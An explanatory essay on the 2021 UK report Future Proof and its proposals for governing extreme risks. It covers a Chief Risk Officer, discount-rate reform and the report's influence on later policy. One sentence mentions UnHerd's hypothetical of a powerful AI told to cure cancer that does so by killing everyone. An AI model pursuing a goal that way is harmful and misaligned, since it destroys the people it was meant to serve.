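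Government also lacks two things that help the model work in a bank. The Financial Markets Standards Board says that final accountability rests with a company's board, whereas the proposed Oversight Committee would have no power over ministers. Since 2016, British banks have had to make named senior managers responsible for particular areas and directly accountable for failures there. The model would probably still do some good in government, since someone outside each department would read its plans. But the Office should not run projects itself, because a Chief Risk Officer who pays for a project is poorly placed to judge it. Ord's £4.14 million fund pushes the Office towards running them.

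*Future Proof* considers widening the remit of the National Audit Office as a cheaper alternative, but objects that auditors would lack the Institute's expertise in extreme risks. The Office could fix this by hiring the Institute's six subject experts, who would cost about £474,000 a year on Ord's figures. Its auditors already report to Parliament and have access to government records, so widening their remit looks like a good way to provide the independent audit. They would be less suited to forecasting dangers from new technology, and by law they cannot question the merits of the government's policy objectives. They also could not replace the Chief Risk Officer, because if they assigned risks to ministers, they would be auditing their own decisions.

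### Four proposals beyond the three lines

Ord and colleagues wanted the UK to use its 2021 presidency of the G7 group of rich democracies to promote resilience to all extreme risks. Countries would commit a share of national income to resilience, as NATO members do for defence and rich countries do for aid. The comparison with aid is awkward because the UK cut its aid budget from 0.7% to 0.5% of national income that year. Ord and colleagues also proposed finance agreed before a crisis, a global service for predicting crises, and annual meetings of countries' chief risk officers.

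The most ambitious part was a Treaty on the Risks to the Future of Humanity, to be backed by UN Security Council resolutions. The barrister Guglielmo Verdirame, who proposed the idea, saw it as part of a settlement after an international investigation into China's conduct over Covid-19. That was a difficult place to start, because China can veto Security Council resolutions. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience later suggested beginning with lighter arrangements among like-minded countries. International work has since gone ahead one risk at a time. The UK hosted the first global AI safety summit in November 2023, and members of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025. Both are narrower than the proposed treaty, which would also have covered unforeseen dangers.

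The standing red team would cost £800,000 a year and rehearse disasters such as a cyberattack on infrastructure, a long loss of internet access or the release of a virus. In Ord's working paper it is a cybersecurity team of six. *Future Proof* adds the virus exercise without increasing the budget, so the team might have lacked the biologists to make it useful. Ord and colleagues warn that a red team without the right knowledge can create a false sense of security. They also wanted the team to carry out its own recommendations, which would make it less independent the next time it tested the same system. The Pegasus exercise has since tested the government's pandemic plans, but a permanent team could return a year later to check whether the faults had been fixed.

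A Defence Software Safety Authority would regulate military systems that use AI. Ord suggests that it should ask what would happen to national defence if every system of one type failed at once, and what an enemy could do by compromising a supplier. People who argued for buying an experimental system would remain personally accountable for it throughout the system's life. *Future Proof* puts the authority's cost at £5 million a year, while Ord's working paper allows £538,000 for six staff, and neither explains the difference. The Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive on dependable AI is a Joint Service Publication, the form Ord and colleagues recommended. The directive provides rules, but a regulator would also need staff who could stop a programme from breaking them.

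Ord and colleagues also wanted a full study of how to make the electricity grid more resilient while the country was rebuilding it for renewable energy. The study would produce standards for identifying threats, a timetable and an estimate of the resources needed. But they had already chosen some measures without waiting for the study, including small local grids that could survive a long blackout and wireless networks that could repair themselves within minutes of a cyberattack. A study should first compare these with simpler measures, such as holding more spare parts.

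### The discount rate

The remaining proposal has had a clear result. Departments use HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2013) to judge whether a policy is worth its cost. The manual gives less weight to costs and benefits the further they lie in the future:

present value = future value ÷ (1 + discount rate)^years.

In 2021 the standard discount rate was 3.5%, so a £1 billion loss in 30 years counted as about £356 million. Spending more than that to prevent it would have looked like poor value.

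*Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026) breaks the old rate into three parts: 0.5% for "pure time preference", which means valuing a benefit less simply because it comes later; 2% because people were expected to grow richer by 2% a year and so gain less from each extra pound; and 1% for the risk of catastrophe. Ord and colleagues wanted to set pure time preference to zero, which alone would have lowered the rate to 3%, because they saw no reason to treat future generations as less important. They also pointed out that the formula does not work for major disasters, which can make future people poorer, so that an extra pound would be worth more to them than it is to us.

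The Treasury has now adopted a 3% rate, but not for these reasons. Freeman and Groom kept pure time preference at 0.5%. They lowered expected growth to 1.5% a year, gave it slightly more weight, and subtracted 0.5% for rare economic disasters:

0.5% + (1.25 × 1.5%) − 0.5% = 1.875%.

After comparing this with government bond yields, a survey and international guidelines, they chose 2% and added 1 percentage point for the risk of ordinary projects. At 3%, the £1 billion loss is valued at about £412 million.

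The change matters more over longer periods. HM Treasury previously lowered the rate to 3% for years 31 to 75 and to 2.5% after that. Freeman and Groom recommended 2.5% for years 31 to 75 and 2.25% for the next fifty. On their schedule, a £1 billion loss 100 years from now counts as about £78 million, compared with £51 million on the Treasury's.

Their most relevant recommendation for extreme risks is a 1.5% discount rate for "social insurance" projects, such as pandemic preparedness, which help most when society is doing badly. At that rate, the loss in 30 years would count as £640 million. The recommendation is close to Ord and colleagues' own argument that preparing for disasters is like buying insurance, and it would help such projects much more than the cut to 3%.

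The Treasury accepted 15 of the 23 recommendations in full and five in part, according to the University of York (2026), where Freeman works. The new approach entered the Green Book on 28 October 2026. HM Treasury's *Green Book Discount Rate Review 2026* (2026) traces the review to concerns that several stakeholders raised in 2025. Reuters' *Britain eases infrastructure approval rules to boost investment* (2026) presents the lower rate as part of a plan to increase investment across the country.

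## How was the report received, and how far has it shaped UK risk governance?

*Future Proof* opens with seven endorsements, mostly from people with long experience of British politics and security. Baroness Neville-Jones, a member of Parliament's Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy, called better management of extreme risks "a financial no-brainer". Lord Browne was a former defence secretary, Sir Oliver Letwin was a former minister for national resilience, and Lord Harris chaired the National Preparedness Commission. The others were Lord Rees, the Astronomer Royal; Wera Hobhouse, an MP; and Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defence.

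The endorsements show that the authors could get attention for their proposals, but not that the proposals would work. Rees had co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, where Browne was a visiting researcher and five of the report's eleven authors worked or held affiliations. Browne and Rees also praised the authors' expertise more than their plan. Browne hoped that officials would use what Ord and colleagues had to offer, and Rees was glad to see experts set out a research agenda, but neither mentioned a Chief Risk Officer.

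Early press coverage was friendly. Axios' *The world needs a chief risk officer* (2021) came out three days after the report and called it "required reading", the phrase Letwin had used in his endorsement. UnHerd (2021) discussed it alongside the example of a powerful AI that is told to rid the world of cancer and does so by killing everyone. Matthew Clifford, an investor, interviewed Mercer, Dannreuther and Lewis for his podcast the week after the launch. The authors also wrote articles, including one for the think tank's website in which Ord and Dannreuther compared the moment to 1945 and asked the government for "a concrete plan of action". The Government Actuary's Department examined the idea of a Chief Risk Officer more critically in 2022 and favoured a much weaker version.

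Critics have mostly targeted the field behind the report. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who both came from that field, argued in *Democratising Risk* (2021) that a small, unrepresentative group had defined existential risk around its own hopes for a high-technology future. They wanted more democratic control over how societies handle such dangers. In 2023 Politico reported complaints that people linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, were steering British AI policy towards distant threats. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience says it draws on some of the movement's ideas, along with business risk management and other sources.

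An offer Ord made to a House of Lords committee in early 2021 illustrates this criticism. He wrote that philanthropists might contribute about £5 million towards his proposed risk bodies, and that about 20 experts were interested in leading or working in them. On his figures, £5 million would have paid for the National Extreme Risks Institute for nearly five years. The money would have made the Institute easier to set up, but donors with firm views about which risks matter most would have been funding the body that advised the government on that question. Endowing the Institute with public money and recruiting openly would have avoided most of this problem.

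### From Chief Risk Officer to Head of Resilience

In July 2021 the government asked for evidence to inform its promised resilience strategy. Penny Mordaunt, then Paymaster General, said the government needed to "follow and understand" work like that of Ord's institute at Oxford on the threats to humanity from AI, hostile acts and natural disasters. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience later quoted her remark as a sign of progress. She made it within two months of *Future Proof* being published, but she was talking about the institute, which Oxford closed in April 2024, rather than the report. Ord had also already advised the Prime Minister's Office and the Cabinet Office.

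The proposal for a Chief Risk Officer gained stronger support in December 2021 from *Preparing for Extreme Risks*, the report of a House of Lords committee on risk assessment and planning. The committee found that nobody formally audited departments' preparations. Roger Hargreaves, who ran the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, told it that his approach was "carrot rather than stick".

Departments had also failed to act on what they already knew, a problem that better forecasts would not have fixed. In 2016 officials rehearsed an outbreak of MERS, a coronavirus, in Exercise Alice, which raised questions about quarantine, protective equipment and public messaging that arose again in 2020. Exercise Cygnus, held the same year, showed that the country could not cope with a severe influenza pandemic. Karen Reddin, who took part, blamed competing priorities such as Brexit for a "lack of will" to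 apply its lessons.

The committee therefore proposed an Office for Preparedness and Resilience, outside government departments and headed by a Government Chief Risk Officer. It would set standards, audit every department against them and keep a digital library of lessons from exercises and emergencies. Ministers would sign annual reports on their departments for Parliament to debate.

The Lords kept the job title from *Future Proof* but changed the design. *Future Proof* proposed one body to oversee departments and a separate institute to audit the whole system, including the overseer. The Lords put standards and audits in a single Office, advised by a council of experts. They didn't propose that its head should assign risks to ministers, and they left the NSRA with the Secretariat. Their version is simpler and would need fewer officials to coordinate with one another. Its weakness is that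 the Office would audit departments against standards it had written itself, so its audits could easily miss whatever the standards left out.

The UK Government replied in March 2022 that it agreed with the "spirit" of the committee's work. It said it had separately identified many of the same improvements from its own exercises and a National Audit Office report. In the Resilience Framework, published in December 2022, the government promised a Head of Resilience to oversee departments' emergency planning and help them work together.

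The House of Lords debated the committee's report in January 2023 (*Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report)*, 2023). Lord Arbuthnot, who had chaired the committee, reminded the House that officials had expected a coronavirus to kill up to 100 people, and that some 211,000 had since died. The minister confirmed that the government had chosen to strengthen the existing system, in which one department leads on each risk, rather than create a new body. It would also set up a subcommittee of the National Security Council where ministers could discuss resilience, which met one of the Lords' requests. The government had suspended the subcommittee's predecessor in July 2019, six months before the first British cases of Covid-19.

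Some people wanted ministers to face stronger pressure than any official could apply. One peer told the House of Lords about Letwin's call for a national resilience Act modelled on the Climate Change Act. Another UK Parliament committee had asked for a powerful chief risk officer, and a witness later complained to it that the government still hadn't appointed one.

The Covid-19 Inquiry reached similar conclusions. As Coussins recalls, its first report, published in July 2024, called the structures for emergency planning "labyrinthine in their complexity". The Inquiry recommended that the Cabinet Office take over from lead departments in preparing for emergencies that affect the whole country, that red teams challenge plans, and that an independent statutory body advise on preparedness and assess it. In January 2025 the government agreed to a stronger centre and a national pandemic exercise,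 but did not commit to the statutory body. The Resilience Action Plan of July 2025 kept responsibility within the existing structures.

A new House of Lords committee, chaired by Coussins, tried again on 16 November 2026 with *Are we ready?* (2026). The committee asked for a Cabinet minister responsible only for resilience, a Chief Resilience Officer to support that minister, and an annual statement to Parliament by the Prime Minister. The officer would be a Permanent Secretary, the rank of the civil servant who runs a department.

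| Post | Rank | Main powers | Independence | Attention to extreme risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief Risk Officer, *Future Proof* (2021) | Very senior | Assign risks to ministers and check their plans | Some: ideally in the Cabinet Office, but also reporting to an Oversight Committee | The main purpose |
| Government Chief Risk Officer, Lords (2021) | Head of a public body | Set standards and audit departments | High | Unlikely but severe risks, among others |
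| Head of Resilience, government (2022) | Official below Permanent Secretary | Oversee and coordinate planning | Low | Part of a general job |
| Chief Resilience Officer, Lords (2026) | Permanent Secretary | Support a Cabinet minister | Probably low | Mostly national threats |

The government created the weakest of the four. The 2026 proposal would add seniority but probably little independence, because an official who supports a minister can't easily tell the public that the minister's plans are poor. The Office the Lords proposed in 2021 would be better placed to say so.

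The two Lords committees also disagree about ministers. The 2021 committee doubted that a new minister would solve the problem, after Letwin told it that such a minister would be "starved of funds" and would lack the standing to challenge the Chancellor. An annual statement by the Prime Minister would partly address this objection, since the Prime Minister can overrule the Chancellor and would have to explain the results in public.

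Coussins and her colleagues also have different concerns. The summary of their House of Lords report concentrates on hostile states, cyberattacks and supply chains. The UK imports 80% of the active ingredient for penicillin antibiotics from China, and its last antibiotics factory closed in 2025. A long shortage could kill many people in Britain without being an extreme risk in Ord's sense, which requires global reach. The summary does quote the head of MI5 on AI "supercharging" dangers that include biological weapons, but a Chief Resilience Officer with these priorities might still spend very little time on unaligned AI.

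### Changes to the risk assessment

The NSRA changed more than the government's structure did. In 2021 it assessed every risk over a two-year period. Hargreaves defended this to the House of Lords committee, saying that officials could describe a risk in more detail over a short period. Sir Patrick Vallance, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, disagreed: "If you take a two-year outlook, you get the wrong answer." The committee wanted a five-year assessment, updated every year, and a 15-year assessment for chronic, unlikely and especially serious risks.

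Officials have since extended the period to five years for accidents and natural hazards, but not for malicious acts. The deliberate release of an engineered pathogen, one of the dangers that most worry Ord, is therefore still assessed over two years. In the 2023 debate, Lord Clement-Jones asked why the government would not commit to looking beyond five years. The government's chronic risks analysis, published in July 2025, partly addresses his concern and covers AI. But it is a separate document, so it doesn't rate slow-moving dangers on the same scale as floods and terrorist attacks.

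Like *Future Proof*, the Lords committee called for a vulnerability rating for each risk. It also asked for several scenarios for any risk that could take different forms, and for examples of how one failure could set off others. The public Register still ranks risks by likelihood and impact, using a reasonable worst case for each. It shows how severe a pandemic could be, but not whether the country is better prepared for one than it was in 2020.

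In the 2023 debate, the minister told the House of Lords that the changes to the NSRA had drawn on the committee's work and on a review by the Royal Academy of Engineering. This is direct evidence that the committee had some influence. It is much weaker evidence that *Future Proof* did, because the report acknowledged in June 2021 that an external review of the method was already under way.

### Did the report cause any of this?

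*Future Proof* called for a Chief Risk Officer in June 2021, and a parliamentary committee did the same six months later, but the timing doesn't show that the report influenced the committee. The Lords had appointed the committee in October 2020. By the time it finished hearing witnesses, three weeks after *Future Proof* came out, it had questioned 85 people and received 99 written submissions. One submission was from Ord, who had described the three lines of defence, with the same costs as in the report, before the government published its Integrated Review in March 2021. His ideas could therefore have influenced the committee without the report.

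The shared vocabulary has a similar explanation. The committee's call for evidence, issued in December 2020, asked what people understood by "extreme risk". Whittlestone and Hobson's *Submission of Evidence to The House of Lords Select Committee* defined the term to cover global catastrophic and existential risks. Whittlestone then contributed to *Future Proof*, which cites that submission beside its own definition. The two reports would therefore have used similar terms even if no one on the committee had read *Future Proof*.

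The Lords may have taken their title for the senior post from *Future Proof* or the Future of Humanity Institute working paper behind it. Both call the post a Chief Risk Officer, and the Lords chose nearly the same title, whereas Ord called it a Deputy National Security Adviser in his evidence. But large companies have had chief risk officers for years, and the committee heard from insurers and professional risk managers who would have known the term. In arguing for an independent body, the committee cites Letwin, the statistician Sir David Spiegelhalter, the engineer Brian Collins and Tim Stone of the Nuclear Industry Association.

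Several people connected with *Future Proof* also took part in the Lords committee's inquiry. Browne and Rees endorsed the report while sitting on the committee. Letwin, who also endorsed it, gave evidence on 9 June 2021, a week after *Future Proof* was published, as the House of Lords' *Risk assessment and risk planning* (2021) records. Other witnesses included Harris, as well as Nelson and Millett, who had worked on the biosecurity chapter. Another committee member told the House of Lords in 2023 that Rees's writing had encouraged them to join the committee, in the hope of tackling existential risks from technologies such as AI.

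This overlap makes the report's influence more plausible but harder to prove. Browne or Rees could have brought an idea from the report into the committee's private discussions, but they could just as easily have endorsed the report because they already agreed with it. Letwin had published a book about the collapse of critical infrastructure before *Future Proof* appeared, so Ord's influence isn't needed to explain his demand for an independent watchdog.

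The authors have since had access to people in power. Leung became a leader of the AI Security Institute, and the technology department invited the think tank to present its analysis of DNA screening. Clifford, the podcast host, became chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency in 2022 and the Prime Minister's representative for the 2023 AI summit. These connections matter more for AI and biosecurity than for risk management, where the government has been least willing to do what the report asked. Leung's career is also poor evidence of the report's influence, because the government wanted AI experts in 2023 and had good reason to hire her even if she had not written part of a chapter in 2021.

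In the 2022 paper it issued with Ord and the Cambridge centre, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience listed the Lords report and the National AI Strategy as encouraging progress, without saying that it had brought either about. It also said that officials were "already" exploring the three lines of defence across Whitehall, but gave no example. The claim is believable, but even if true it would be little evidence of the report's influence, because the Treasury's *Orange Book*, a guide to risk management, had recommended the model to departments for their own organisational risks before *Future Proof* came out.

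Covid-19 gave people with no connection to the think tank the same reasons for reform, and ChatGPT later did the same for AI. In November 2021, two weeks before the Lords reported, a National Audit Office review of the pandemic response found that the government had little oversight of departments' plans and had failed to learn from its exercises. The review did not rely on a theory of existential risk.

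By December 2026 the government had not set up any of the distinctive parts of Ord's plan, which were the eight Risk Ownership Units, the National Extreme Risks Institute and the committee to connect them with a Chief Risk Officer. Even one of these would have given the report a strong claim to credit. The government did adopt a longer horizon for some risks and a stronger centre, but Vallance, two Lords committees or the Covid-19 Inquiry had asked for those as well. *Future Proof* probably helped to keep the idea of a Chief Risk Officer in circulation, and the Lords may have taken the title from it, but it is hard to credit the report with any more influence on risk governance.
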